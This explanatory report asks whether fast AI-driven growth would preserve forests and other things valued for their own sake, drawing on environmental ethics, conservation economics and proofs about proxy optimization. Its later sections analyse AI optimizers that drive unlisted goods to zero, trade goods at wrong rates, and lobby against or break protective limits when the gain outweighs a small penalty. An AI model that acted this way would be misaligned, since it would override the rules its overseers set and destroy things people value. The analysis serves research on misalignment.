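# Will AI-driven economies preserve things valued for their own sake?

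## What it means to keep something for its own sake in a growing economy

An AI-driven economy is one in which AI systems do most of the work and make many of the decisions about production and investment. Some forecasters expect such an economy to grow many times faster than today's. Old forests, rare insects, languages with a few hundred speakers and medieval town centres add little or nothing to output. People keep many such things today, at some cost, and often say they do so for the things' own sake. A much richer economy could afford to keep more of them, but it might also have more uses for the space, materials and attention they take up.

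Suppose a forest stands on flat ground beside a power line. Nobody logs it and few people walk in it. The owner could earn rent by clearing the land for crops, and might earn more by clearing it for a solar field or a factory. The rent the owner gives up by keeping the forest is what economists call its opportunity cost.

How fast that cost might rise depends partly on how fast the economy grows, and estimates of that growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the historical trend in world output, 2.07% a year, with several AI scenarios. One adds only 0.12 of a percentage point to that rate. Another, based on a forecast by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has output growing by 30% a year from 2028. The economy doubles in about 34 years at the historical rate and in a little over two and a half at 30%. After twenty years at 30%,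 it is 190 times its starting size, which would take about 256 years at the historical rate. If the rent on the forest's ground kept pace, an owner who now turns down $100 a hectare would then be turning down $19,000. Rent need not rise that fast, since food might get cheaper and the solar panels might go in a desert. But owners could face far more financial pressure to clear the trees than they do now, so it matters what kind of reasons they have for keeping them.

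### Two distinctions about value

A thing has instrumental value if it is a means to something else. It has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, regardless of its usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) gives the example of a wild plant, which has instrumental value if it yields a medicine or people enjoy looking at it. The plant also has final value if it would still be worth something without those benefits.

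One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking why something is good. The same encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example that helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, which is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. The answers must eventually reach something whose goodness doesn't derive from anything else. A villager who wants to keep a forest because it holds back floods values it for keeping houses dry, while one who wants to keep it because it is a forest and four hundred years old values it for its own sake.

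Philosophers often call this "intrinsic value", a confusing phrase because it has other meanings. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, separates the claim that nature has non-instrumental value from the claim that nature has value independently of anyone's valuing it. The first claim is about which things are worth caring about for themselves, and the second is about where value comes from. People often confuse the two and conclude that if all value comes from human attitudes, then a forest can only be useful. O'Neill answers that humans could be the source of all value without being the only things valued for their own sake. Someone who thinks that moral statements merely express approval and disapproval can still approve of natural ecosystems for their own sake. Conversely, the philosopher W. D. Ross believed in moral facts that hold whatever anyone feels, but thought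 that a universe without minds would contain nothing good.

So a thing can have final value because people care about it. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) defends a view of this kind, which she finds in Kant, that rational choice can make a thing good as an end. If the forest's final value depends on someone caring about it, that value may change when the land passes to an owner who feels nothing for it. If its value doesn't depend on anyone caring, that owner would be making a mistake about the forest.

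The value of rare and old things often depends on their relation to other things. A species is rare only because there are few others like it, and O'Neill points out that people may value wilderness for the absence of human marks, which is a relation to humans but not a use to them. Because things can be valued for their own sake on such grounds, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use "final" for what is valuable for its own sake and "intrinsic" for value that rests on a thing's internal properties. If machines planted an exact copy of an ancient wood today, it could still lack what people valued in the original.

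### The last man

The best-known test of whether people believe nonhuman things can be valuable for their own sake comes from the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. In 1973 he asked readers to imagine the last man alive after the collapse of the world. The man destroys every living thing he can, perhaps painlessly, and nobody will be left to miss any of it.

According to Lamb's *The Last Man* (2018), Routley used the story to challenge a principle of liberty that he took to be at the core of Western ethics: people may do as they wish so long as they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Under this principle, the last man does nothing wrong. Routley judged that the last man does act wrongly, and concluded that the principle must be rejected.

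Routley's second version is closer to a growing economy. Here the last people are numerous, and know that radiation has ended human reproduction. They humanely kill all the wild animals, farm all the arable land intensively and turn the remaining forests into quarries or plantations. They may do it to meet reasonable needs, or just to keep everyone employed. Routley thought they too behave badly. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott later retold the story with the last people acting out of bitterness, and Lamb objects that this spoils it. Routley's version sets a real benefit against what the last people destroy, and there is hardly any benefit to weigh if they act out of spite.

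Lamb notes that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value, although most readers now take the story to show that nature has it. The paper's argument rests on the judgement that the acts are wrong, and critics challenged that judgement. Don Mannison, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, held that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". He also asked what anyone could say to a person who did not share the intuition, since surveying people's responses would not show which was right. G. E. Moore had come to a similar view decades earlier. In 1903 he argued that a beautiful world which nobody could ever see would still be better than a heap of filth, but by 1942 he thought that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience.

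O'Neill has a good reply to the first part of Mannison's objection. People alive now can have attitudes about times when nobody is alive, just as they can hope that their great-grandchildren will escape poverty, so even someone who traces all value to human feeling can condemn the last man. This shows that the intuition against the last man is coherent, but it gives a person or machine without that intuition no reason to adopt it.

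People who agree that the forest has final value may still disagree about what follows. According to the encyclopedia's entry on environmental ethics, philosophers commonly agree that such value creates at least a provisional duty to protect the thing, or to refrain from damaging it. O'Neill thinks that nature has value independently of human valuing, but that this alone creates no duty, so the defender of nature still has to show that the value contributes to human well-being. Other philosophers think that duties to present and future people are reason enough to protect the environment. Their position seems secure as long as people depend on nature. Xander Balwit argues in an essay for The Latecomer that this dependence may end, and that if laboratories synthesize all medicines and machines pollinate the crops, nature's usefulness becomes a much weaker reason to protect it.

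### What economists count

For a long time economists left most of this out. The ecologist Aldo Leopold complained in the 1940s that of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin, probably no more than 5% could be sold, eaten or otherwise put to economic use, and that people who loved the rest had to invent economic excuses for saving them. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, answered the complaint in 1967. If people care whether a canyon or a species survives, Krutilla argued, then its loss is a cost like any other, and a calculation that omits it favours the developer. (He also argued that growth would make untouched nature more valuable relative to what replaces it.) Economists now commonly divide what people would pay to keep a forest into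 four parts:

- Use value comes from the timber and clean water, and also from walks and views.
- Option value is the worth of being able to use the forest later, when nobody yet knows whether they will want to. It matters because clearing is hard to undo. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year.
- Bequest value is what it is worth to people now to hand the forest on to later generations.
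- Existence value is what people would give up so that the forest continues to exist, even if they never use or visit it.

Existence value comes closest to final value because it is what remains when present and future use are excluded. But it is an amount that people would pay, and people pay for mixed reasons. Krutilla had in mind members of groups like the Sierra Club, who feel "acute distress" at the loss of a species. Someone who gives money only to avoid their own distress is treating the species as a means to peace of mind. The amount also depends on people's wealth. A poor village may revere a grove but be able to offer very little for it, while a billionaire may offer a large sum on a whim. In Routley's story, existence value disappears with the last man because nobody is left who could give anything up, but final value remains if Routley's intuition is sound. Existence value is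 still the best measure available, though it does not directly measure how much a thing matters.

### How a thing survives an optimizing economy

A person, firm or machine optimizes by scoring the available options and choosing the one with the highest score. The quantity being scored is called the objective. Suppose that a firm owns the forest and its objective is profit. Left standing, the forest brings in $5 a hectare from hunting licences, while a solar field would bring in $900, so the firm builds the solar field. It would do this even if it had nothing against the forest, because the age of the trees is not part of the score.

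The forest can survive this comparison through explicit protection, meaning a law, treaty, property right or built-in rule that forbids converting a thing to other uses. It can also survive because whoever compares the options values the forest for its own sake. This is an emergent preference if nobody imposed it and it arose in people as they grew richer or in AI systems through training. Finally, the forest can survive through neglect, because the solar field wouldn't pay on that site and nobody needs the space. For example, when farmers raise their yields and abandon their worst fields, trees grow back as a by-product of higher productivity.

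In practice the routes interact. John Muir, the naturalist who founded the Sierra Club, campaigned for Yosemite out of something like religious love. His preference led to legal protection in 1890, when Congress passed the Yosemite Act, which Banzhaf calls the first conservation act explicitly tied to keeping land wild. In 1906 San Francisco sought permission to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite, for its water supply. Gifford Pinchot, a former head of the US Forest Service, acknowledged to Congress that the valley had its appeal but called the city's need "overwhelming". The city won permission for the dam after a seven-year fight.

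Scenarios of an AI economy can be vague about how preservation would come about. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a world in which preserves cover 99% of the territory. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critical essay, puts natural preserves today at 18.43% and questions where the rest came from. Perhaps people leave as work moves to robot industrial zones and homes to dense new settlements. According to the essay, this probably would not preserve much of worth, because buildings collapse without upkeep and even places like Yosemite need maintenance. Alternatively, governments might plan and negotiate the preserves, in which case somebody must decide who moves and what to keep. Upkeep matters more for a language, which is lost if everyone neglects it for a century, than for a forest, which can often do without people for that long.

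How far neglect can be relied on to preserve nature depends on how much land an AI economy would use. A commenter on the essay expects early superhuman AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably between ten and ten thousand times less. Balwit expects greater pressure on land, and thinks that any nature left in a few centuries will probably be there because people chose to protect it.

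### Why land is the test case, and where it may mislead

Natural land, meaning land that people do not use for crops, pasture or towns, is the best place to look for evidence. Estimates of how much land people had cleared go back thousands of years, and satellites have observed forests since the 1970s. Researchers can measure the area of natural land and compare it across countries, which is much harder to do with the health of a language. Leaving land alone also means giving up income wherever somebody would pay to farm it or build on it. Societies also differ in how much they clear. Poor ones clear land as they grow, while many rich ones clear less or let some return to its natural state, for reasons that researchers dispute.

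The test is still imperfect. Forests are useful, so a forest's survival does not show that anybody valued it for its own sake. Area is also a crude measure, because many statistics count timber plantations as forest. Routley's last people could replace every wild wood with planted rows, and those statistics would show no loss of forest.

The lessons are even harder to apply to AI, partly because of the speed of growth. In 1958 Krutilla co-wrote a book that treated the beauty of wilderness as outside economic efficiency, and he didn't publish his change of mind until 1967. By then Idaho Power was completing the last of three dams in Hells Canyon, one of the places the book had analysed. An economy growing 30% a year becomes more than ten times larger in nine years. At that pace, laws and tastes that once took generations to form might come too late. But incomes would rise just as fast, and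 if the wish to preserve things follows income closely, it might develop early.

An AI-driven economy may also change who decides whether the forest is kept. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that even the *AI 2040* scenario, intended as a slowdown, has only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. If most income went to the owners of machines, everyone else could afford to pay less to keep the forest. Its existence value, which economists measure by what people would pay, could then fall even if people cared about the forest as much as before. Voting might or might not make up for that.

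Some of those deciding what to keep may be AI systems. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the human wish to preserve nature is a selective quirk of our species. People rally to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out largely unnoticed. An AI system might have no such wish, or might want to preserve different things. But AI systems learn from human writing, a good deal of it by people like Muir and Leopold. It is an open question whether a system trained on their books comes to share their preference or only learns to describe it.

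## Economic theory: how growth changes the cost and value of leaving land alone

Growth can raise both the rent the forest's land would earn if it were cleared and the amount people would pay to keep the trees standing. Economists have been studying which rises faster since 1967, when John Krutilla's "Conservation Reconsidered" brought existence value into economics.

Krutilla was responding to *Scarcity and Growth*, in which Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had documented four years earlier that food and raw materials had not become more expensive over time, because people kept finding new materials and techniques to replace the old. According to Banzhaf, Krutilla concluded that conservationists' traditional worry, saving resources for future generations, "may now be outmoded by advances in technology". But while technology can make up for the loss of a dam site, since engineers can build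 a power station somewhere else, it can't produce a second Grand Canyon. As the economy grows, manufactured goods multiply while the stock of wilderness stays fixed or shrinks, so people should become willing to give up more and more goods to keep what is left. Krutilla doubted that market prices would reflect this. Anyone who likes knowing that a canyon exists can enjoy the knowledge for free, so the canyon's owner gets offers mainly from people who want to build on it.

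Fixed supply alone doesn't guarantee that nature's relative value will rise. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) gives conditions that together guarantee it. Produced goods must be poor substitutes for what a natural area offers. Demand for the area must respond more strongly to income and price than demand for produced goods in general, and people must spend a smaller share of their budgets on it than on those goods. The condition about substitutes has been the most contested.

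### Hells Canyon

A dispute over damming Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, gave Krutilla a chance to put numbers on the argument. A group of four private utilities wanted to build a dam at High Mountain Sheep, downstream of Idaho Power's three dams, and the Federal Power Commission approved it. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back by six votes to two and told the commission to consider whether anyone should dam that stretch of river at all. Krutilla testified in 1969.

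A power dam becomes less useful as an economy grows. People would get electricity without it, so its benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source. That saving shrinks as new power stations replace old ones and generate electricity more cheaply. Meanwhile, more people, with more income, leisure and schooling, want to visit wild rivers.

In a simple version of the model, preserving a place yields benefits of b this year, and these grow at rate a. People discount the future at rate r, meaning that they value a benefit one year away at a fraction r less than the same benefit today. Growth offsets part of this discounting, so the present value of each year's benefit is lower than the previous year's by about r − a, and the endless stream adds up to b/(r − a). Development benefits that start at d and shrink at rate k add up to d/(r + k) in present value.

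Suppose the discount rate is 5% and the annual benefits of preservation start at 1 and grow at 3%. Preservation is then worth 1/0.02, or 50. If the annual benefits of development start at d and shrink at 2%, development is worth d/0.07, so d must be 3.5 to match preservation. An analyst who compared only this year's benefits would build whenever d was above 1. If development benefits instead grow at 2%, development is worth d/0.03, and d need only be 1.5 to match preservation.

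| Yearly change in development benefits | Starting benefit needed to tie with preservation |
|---|---|
| −2% | 3.5 |
| 0% | 2.5 |
| +2% | 1.5 |
| +3% | 1.0 |
| +4% | 0.5 |

The calculation for Hells Canyon was more complicated but worked the same way. Fisher and colleagues estimated that an undammed canyon would give visitors $895,000 worth of benefits in the first year, $420,000 of it from fishing and the rest from hunting. A conventional analysis put the dam's benefits at $2.9 million a year, which would have strongly favored building it. They then allowed for progress in other ways of generating power, and under middling assumptions this roughly halved the dam's net present value. They also assumed that demand for visits would grow by 10% a year at first, and that the amount people would pay for a given amount of recreation would grow by 5% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, the first-year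 benefits of preservation then needed to be only $80,122 to match the dam, less than a tenth of their estimate.

The result was sensitive to the forecasts, especially of how fast the amount people would pay would grow. At 4% growth instead of 5%, the required benefit rose to $115,008, and at 6% it fell to $51,700. No forecast in the tested range brought it near $895,000. The calculation reached this result without counting existence value, because it included only benefits to people who fished or hunted there. It is evidence that growth can raise the value of a canyon people use, but it doesn't show how much anyone would have paid to preserve a canyon with no such use.

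Fisher and colleagues concluded that the dam should be built "immediately, if at all". If a dam's advantage is shrinking and it isn't worth building now, it won't be worth building later, unless the forecasts prove wrong, for instance because energy stops getting cheaper. The utilities never built the dam, and Congress barred new dams from that part of the canyon in 1975.

In the preservation formula, the value of preservation rises without limit as a approaches r. With r at 5%, preservation is worth 50 when a is 3%, 100 when it is 4%, and 1,000 when it is 4.9%. When a reaches 5%, every future year counts as much as this one, so the sum is infinite and no finite benefit from development can match it. If development benefits also grow at 5% or more, both sums are infinite and the formula can't rank them.

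This is a reason not to extrapolate a growth rate forever, rather than proof that a forest is infinitely valuable. In the Hells Canyon calculation, preservation benefits initially grew by about 15% a year, well above the 9% discount rate. The total stayed finite because Fisher and colleagues assumed that the canyon would reach its capacity for visitors after twenty years, and that growth in demand for visits would slow to the rate of population growth after fifty. They also checked that the forecast didn't imply absurd prices. Relative to income, the price in the final year was equivalent to a user fee of about $10 at the time they wrote.

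### The value of waiting

The formulas treat future benefits as known, but an owner deciding today can't know what a forest will be worth in thirty years. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher proved in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when a loss is irreversible and people expect to learn more, waiting has a value of its own. Fisher (1987) gives a two-period version in *Aspects of Species Extinction*.

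Suppose clearing the forest earns 1 now and 10 later. Keeping it earns nothing now, and later earns either 18 or nothing, with equal odds, depending on whether its plants turn out to be useful. An owner who compares only averages expects 9 from keeping the forest and 11 from clearing it, so she clears it now. But if she waits, she will find out about the plants before she has to choose. If they are useful, she keeps the forest and gets 18, and if they aren't, she clears it then and gets 10. Waiting earns 14 on average, compared with 11 from clearing now.

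The owner undervalued waiting by 4 because she worked with averages. Economists call this missing amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument doesn't depend on the owner being cautious, since in the example she wants only the highest average return.

The result depends on how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. There might be a case for clearing a corner of the forest if that were the best way to learn about the rest. Fisher thinks this is rarely relevant to habitats, because people find out what a species is good for by studying it and learn little from destroying its habitat.

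Quasi-option value is also temporary. Once the owner knows that the plants are useless, the same reasoning favors clearing the land. If AI systems could catalogue every organism in the forest and store the genomes within a year, much of the reason to wait might be gone by then. The catalogue would not resolve people's uncertainty about what they will care about later.

### What fast growth does to the comparison

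Krutilla's argument suits a dam whose benefits fall over time. For land in general, it may be safer to assume that the benefits of development rise. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that the amount of land is fixed and that landowners as a group always receive the same share of the economy's income. Rent per hectare then grows as fast as output. The amount people would pay to keep a hectare wild grows at the rate of their income growth multiplied by the income elasticity of willingness to pay, which is the percentage by which that amount rises when income rises by one percent. If incomes grow in line with output, willingness to pay keeps up with rent only if the elasticity is at least one.

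Suppose a hectare of forest would earn $100 in rent as farmland, people would together pay $200 to keep it as forest, and the income elasticity of their willingness to pay is 0.5. By the time output has quadrupled, the rent has risen to $400, while willingness to pay has only doubled, also to $400. After that, the land is worth more cleared. Output takes 68 years to quadruple at the historical growth rate of 2.07%, and a little over five years at 30%. In this illustration, faster growth makes the rent overtake willingness to pay sooner but doesn't determine whether it does. If the elasticity were above one, willingness to pay would grow faster than the rent, and faster growth would widen the gap between them sooner. Most survey estimates are below one, though they come from much smaller differences in income than those considered here.

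In a standard model, people get satisfaction from a fixed amount of nature and a growing amount of goods. The income elasticity of willingness to pay for nature then equals one divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily goods can replace nature. If goods replace nature poorly, the elasticity of substitution is below one and willingness to pay grows faster than income, as Krutilla expected. If they replace it well, the elasticity of substitution is above one and willingness to pay grows more slowly than income.

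Fast growth would probably raise interest rates too, because people who expect to be much richer soon want a high return for putting off spending. Suppose output and rents grow by 30% a year and the discount rate rises to 35%. If willingness to pay also grows by 30%, development must start at the same level as preservation to match it in value. If willingness to pay keeps growing at only 3%, as in the earlier example, preservation is worth about 3 instead of 50, and development can match that by starting at 0.16.

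High interest rates threaten slow-growing things in another way. Fisher's 1987 paper also models an owner who harvests a living stock, such as a fishery, for profit. Whatever the owner leaves unharvested is an investment that earns a return equal to the stock's growth rate. If even a depleted stock grows more slowly than capital elsewhere in the economy, the most profitable plan can be to harvest all of it and invest the proceeds. This can happen even when a single owner faces no competition for the stock. By the same logic, a forest that adds 2% to its timber each year might survive where capital earns 2%, but would look like a poor investment where capital earns 30%. Fisher adds a term for the value of the living stock left unharvested, for example as a source of genes for crop breeders. The owner then keeps more of it, though extinction remains possible.

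### Whether land would keep its share of income

The elasticity condition assumes that landowners receive a constant share of income, and there is little research on whether they would in an AI economy. Trammell and Patel (2025), cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. That share has historically been rather flat, and they think it may take a long time to rise substantially. This supports the assumption for the past and perhaps for the first years of an AI boom, though the figure covers all natural resources, not only land.

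The longer run is harder to predict. Growiec and colleagues leave land out of their model, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Taken literally, that would leave landowners with almost nothing. But they also say that these machines need land and energy to operate, and that the supply of land is generally fixed. Owners of a necessary input can usually charge more for it when its supply can't grow with everything else. Land's share of income could therefore rise a great deal once robots are cheap and plentiful.

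Even a large error in the assumed land share changes the required elasticity only modestly. If output grows 30% a year for twenty years, it rises 190-fold. With a constant land share, willingness to pay then needs an elasticity of 1 to keep pace with rent. If the land share quadruples, the required elasticity rises to about 1.26, and if the share falls to a quarter, it drops to about 0.74. An elasticity of 0.5 would be too low in all three cases, although a forest that starts out valued far above its rent could still be worth more than its rent for a while.

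The rent on a particular forest may also differ from the average for all land. The price a developer would pay for a site depends on how much money it saves compared with the next best site, just as the value of a dam depends on the next cheapest source of power. If AI made it cheap to put solar fields in deserts and to grow food on less land, the rent on a remote forest could fall even as total demand for energy rose sharply. Rent on flat ground beside a power line might rise faster than the average.

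### Plastic trees

Krutilla assumed that people would keep wanting real wilderness and that nobody could make a good replacement. Martin Krieger, a planning scholar, challenged both assumptions in a 1973 article in *Science* called "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?". Los Angeles County had recently put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs in a boulevard's median, where construction had left too little soil for living ones. Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments, partly through advertising, and that the same methods could teach them to enjoy substitutes. More people could then have the feeling of being in nature, at lower cost. He also thought that spending heavily to preserve rare places was hard to reconcile with social justice.

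Krieger argues, in effect, that a government or company can choose the growth rate of preservation benefits in Krutilla's model. If a campaign for artificial forests cut that rate from 3% to 1%, the value of preservation in the earlier example would fall from 50 to 25. Nobody would have reason to complain afterwards, because people would be getting what they had come to want. An AI-driven economy might be very good at lowering that rate, since AI could make convincing imitations and persuade people to like them.

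The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in an essay, *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, first published in 1974. He conceded that if satisfying human wants is the only measure of what is good, the case for keeping a wilderness becomes "tenuous indeed" as people get better at satisfying those wants artificially. But he concluded that the measure was wrong. He argued that big environmental choices shape what people value as well as serving the values they already have, so planners who treat wants as fixed overlook how their own decisions change them. He proposed that the law recognise rights in natural objects, as part of a shared agreement about people's responsibilities to each other and to the world.

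Tribe seems right that Krieger's method can't justify itself. Advertising could teach people to love old forests as easily as plastic ones, and since either campaign would leave them satisfied, their satisfaction can't help us choose between the two. Cost could settle the choice, but only for someone who already thinks nothing important is lost with the real forest. A person who values the forest for its own sake has a reason today to oppose a campaign that would stop her caring about it, even if she would be content afterwards. However, Tribe's reply gives up on defending wilderness by adding up what people want, which was Krutilla's whole method, and relies instead on people agreeing to give nature legal protection.

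### Whose willingness to pay

In an article for the magazine *Resources*, Krutilla (1967) warned that if an agency sides with the majority every time it decides about a river or canyon, it will eventually use up every place that a minority treasures. He thought public land should serve each taste in proportion to how many people hold it and how strongly they feel. He pointed out that private markets already do something like this, since custom shops cater to unusual tastes.

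But the comparison with rent favours the forest only if the people who care about it have money. The elasticity condition relies on their incomes growing as fast as output, which may not happen if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Suppose output and land rents grow by 30% a year while the incomes of people who care about the forest grow by 3%. Their willingness to pay would then need an income elasticity of nearly nine to keep up with the rent, unless the people who receive the rest of the income also want to keep the forest.

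## Optimization theory: what happens to things left out of the objective

The amount people would pay to keep a forest affects a decision only if the decision-maker considers it, and a machine told to maximize output might ignore it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved what happens to the things such a machine ignores if it optimizes for long enough.

### The theorem

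They imagine a person who wants a robot to improve the world but can't list everything she cares about. The world has many attributes, such as housing, food, old forest and living languages, and she wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, such as zero hectares of old forest. The robot's objective rises with the attributes on her list and doesn't depend on the rest. Researchers call such an incomplete objective a proxy.

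Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose it converged while some old forest, which isn't in the objective, was still standing. Clearing a hectare wouldn't lower the robot's score, and building housing on the land would raise it, so the score couldn't yet be at its highest. The same is true as long as any forest remains, which means the optimization can converge only once the forest is gone.

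The second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up worse off without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or terrible, and at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but list only two of the four in the objective. Whichever two they list, total value rises at first and then falls.

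Both theorems assume that every attribute competes with the others for resources. A forest on a slope too steep to build on doesn't compete with housing, so the robot gains nothing by clearing it. The theorems also don't cover a forest that keeps the crops watered, because clearing it would lower the score. They apply to things that take up resources and do nothing for the listed goals, which describes many of the things people keep only for their own sake.

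### A forest and everything else

Suppose a country has 100 units of land and other resources to divide between development, x, and forest, y. The true value of a split is ln(x) + ln(y), where ln is the natural logarithm, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80. The best split is 50/50, because at any other split a unit is worth more on the smaller side. An optimizer that maximizes only x puts all 100 units into development. Since ln(0) is minus infinity, no amount of development makes up for losing all the forest.

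If the country starts with 10 units developed and 90 forested, the same optimizer first raises the true value from 6.80 to 7.82, at the even split, then lowers it back to 6.80 by 90/10. An optimizer able to move only 40 units would have stopped at the even split, where the true value is highest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a more general model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a very capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

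The logarithm makes losing the forest infinitely bad, which few people believe. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. He also points out that a limit on how far an attribute can fall can prevent disaster. In his example, the value of the world is the sum of happiness and beauty, and an optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends at a value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at 6, but a gain if it started at 4.

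Neth proposes a different condition. If some unlisted thing is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that thing at its minimum is worse than today's, then optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition seems plausible when resources are fixed, but growth can make it false. If the forest's value is instead ln(1 + y), losing all of it is bad but not infinitely bad. An economy with 2,550 units and no forest scores 7.8, the same as one with 100 units split evenly. At 30% growth, it takes about twelve years to get from 100 units to 2,550. People would be no worse off than before by this measure, but they would have missed a large gain, since keeping 20 units of forest would have raised the score to 10.9.

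### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work within their model. One is to require the robot to leave every unlisted attribute exactly as it is, so that a gain on the proxy is also a true gain. This requirement is hard to impose when nobody knows everything that belongs on the list. It can also be too restrictive, since the country that starts at 10/90 would never develop further.

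Another remedy is for people to revise the list at regular intervals so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. Combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state. In each round, the robot changes only two attributes, giving up some of the one that matters least to gain more of the one that matters most.

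Neth doubts that people could do this in practice. They would have to measure how much each attribute matters, and they used a proxy in the first place because they couldn't. He suggests a less ambitious rule: optimize until things seem to be getting worse, then stop. But he notes that the damage may show up late.

For the things this report covers, a late stop may come after the loss is permanent, and speed makes this more likely. If the country in the example clears one unit a year, it takes 40 years to go from the best split to the point where it is no better off than at the start. At ten units a year, it takes four years.

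### A limit or a weight

A law can protect the forest explicitly by requiring that at least 20 units be kept, which raises the lowest value of y the optimizer can choose. The optimizer's objective can also give the forest some weight, as it would if a person or an AI system preferred to keep it. The table shows how each objective divides the resources between development and forest.

| Objective | With 100 units | With 1,000 units |
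|---|---|---|
| ln(x) | 100/0 | 1,000/0 |
| ln(x), with y at least 20 | 80/20 | 980/20 |
| ln(x) + 0.25 ln(y) | 80/20 | 800/200 |
| x + 20 ln(y) | 80/20 | 980/20 |
| x + 0.9y | 100/0 | 1,000/0 |
| ln(x) + ln(y), the true value | 50/50 | 500/500 |

Under the limit the forest survives, but its share falls from 20% to 2% as the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000. If the true value is right, the 80/20 split is as good as 80 units divided evenly, so the limit at first achieves most of what is possible. The later 980/20 split is only as good as 280 units divided evenly. To prevent this decline, someone would have to keep raising the limit as the economy grew.

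A weight can do better, but only if it has the right form. With ln(x) + 0.25 ln(y), the forest keeps its 20% share. With x + 20 ln(y), each extra unit of development always adds the same amount to the score, so the forest stays at 20 units however rich the economy gets. In the terms of the previous section, willingness to pay for forest has an income elasticity of one in the first case and zero in the second. With x + 0.9y, the forest gets nothing, although its weight is almost as high as development's, because each unit adds slightly more to the score as development.

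Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this last result. They consider proxies that include everything people care about but may trade the goods off at the wrong rates. For every outcome in which no good can increase without another decreasing, even one that sacrifices a good completely, some proxy of this kind leads to that outcome. Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that such proxies exist but don't address how likely training is to produce one.

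Rewarding a means can also lead an agent to neglect the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, describes an agent that gets a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state and then stays there instead of going on to its goal. By analogy, an economy rewarded for accumulating capital might never spend any of it on forests.

### The pressure to lift a limit

Imposing a limit on an optimizer lowers its score by an amount that depends on its objective. Suppose the limit keeps 20 units undeveloped, and x is the number of units developed. If the objective is ln(x), an extra unit of development adds about 1/x to the score, so relaxing the limit by one unit gains about 1/80 when there are 100 units in total and about 1/980 when there are 1,000. The whole limit lowers the score by 0.22 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. If the objective is x itself, relaxing the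 limit by one unit always gains one, and the whole limit always lowers the score by 20.

An optimizer with the objective ln(x) would still have reason to remove the limit as it got richer, if doing so took only resources. With 1,000 units, it could spend 19 on lobbying and be left with 981 instead of 980, which is better under either objective. Both optimizers would spend up to 20 units to remove the limit, and 20 units are easier to spare in a larger economy.

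The difference appears when the optimizer cares about something besides x. Suppose it also counts breaking the law as a loss of 0.1. With the objective ln(x), it breaks the law when it has 100 units, because the gain is 0.22, and obeys when it has 1,000, because the gain is 0.02. With the objective x, the gain is 20 at either size and the 0.1 is never enough. So a mild respect for rules may be sufficient in a rich economy whose decision-makers have mostly had their fill of goods. It does little to restrain a firm that maximizes profit, or an AI system scored on total output. (What today's AI systems actually value is a matter for experiments.)

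The forest fares worse when the economy grows on a fixed amount of land. Suppose the country keeps its 100 units but technology makes each developed unit ten times as productive. If the objective is the logarithm of output, the limit lowers it by the same amount as before. If the objective is output itself, the reduction rises from 20 to 200. Giving the forest a weight in the objective can also protect less of it than before. An optimizer with the objective x + 20 ln(y), where x is now output, would cut the forest from 20 units to 2. An AI-driven economy probably resembles this case more than the one with 1,000 units, at least for land.

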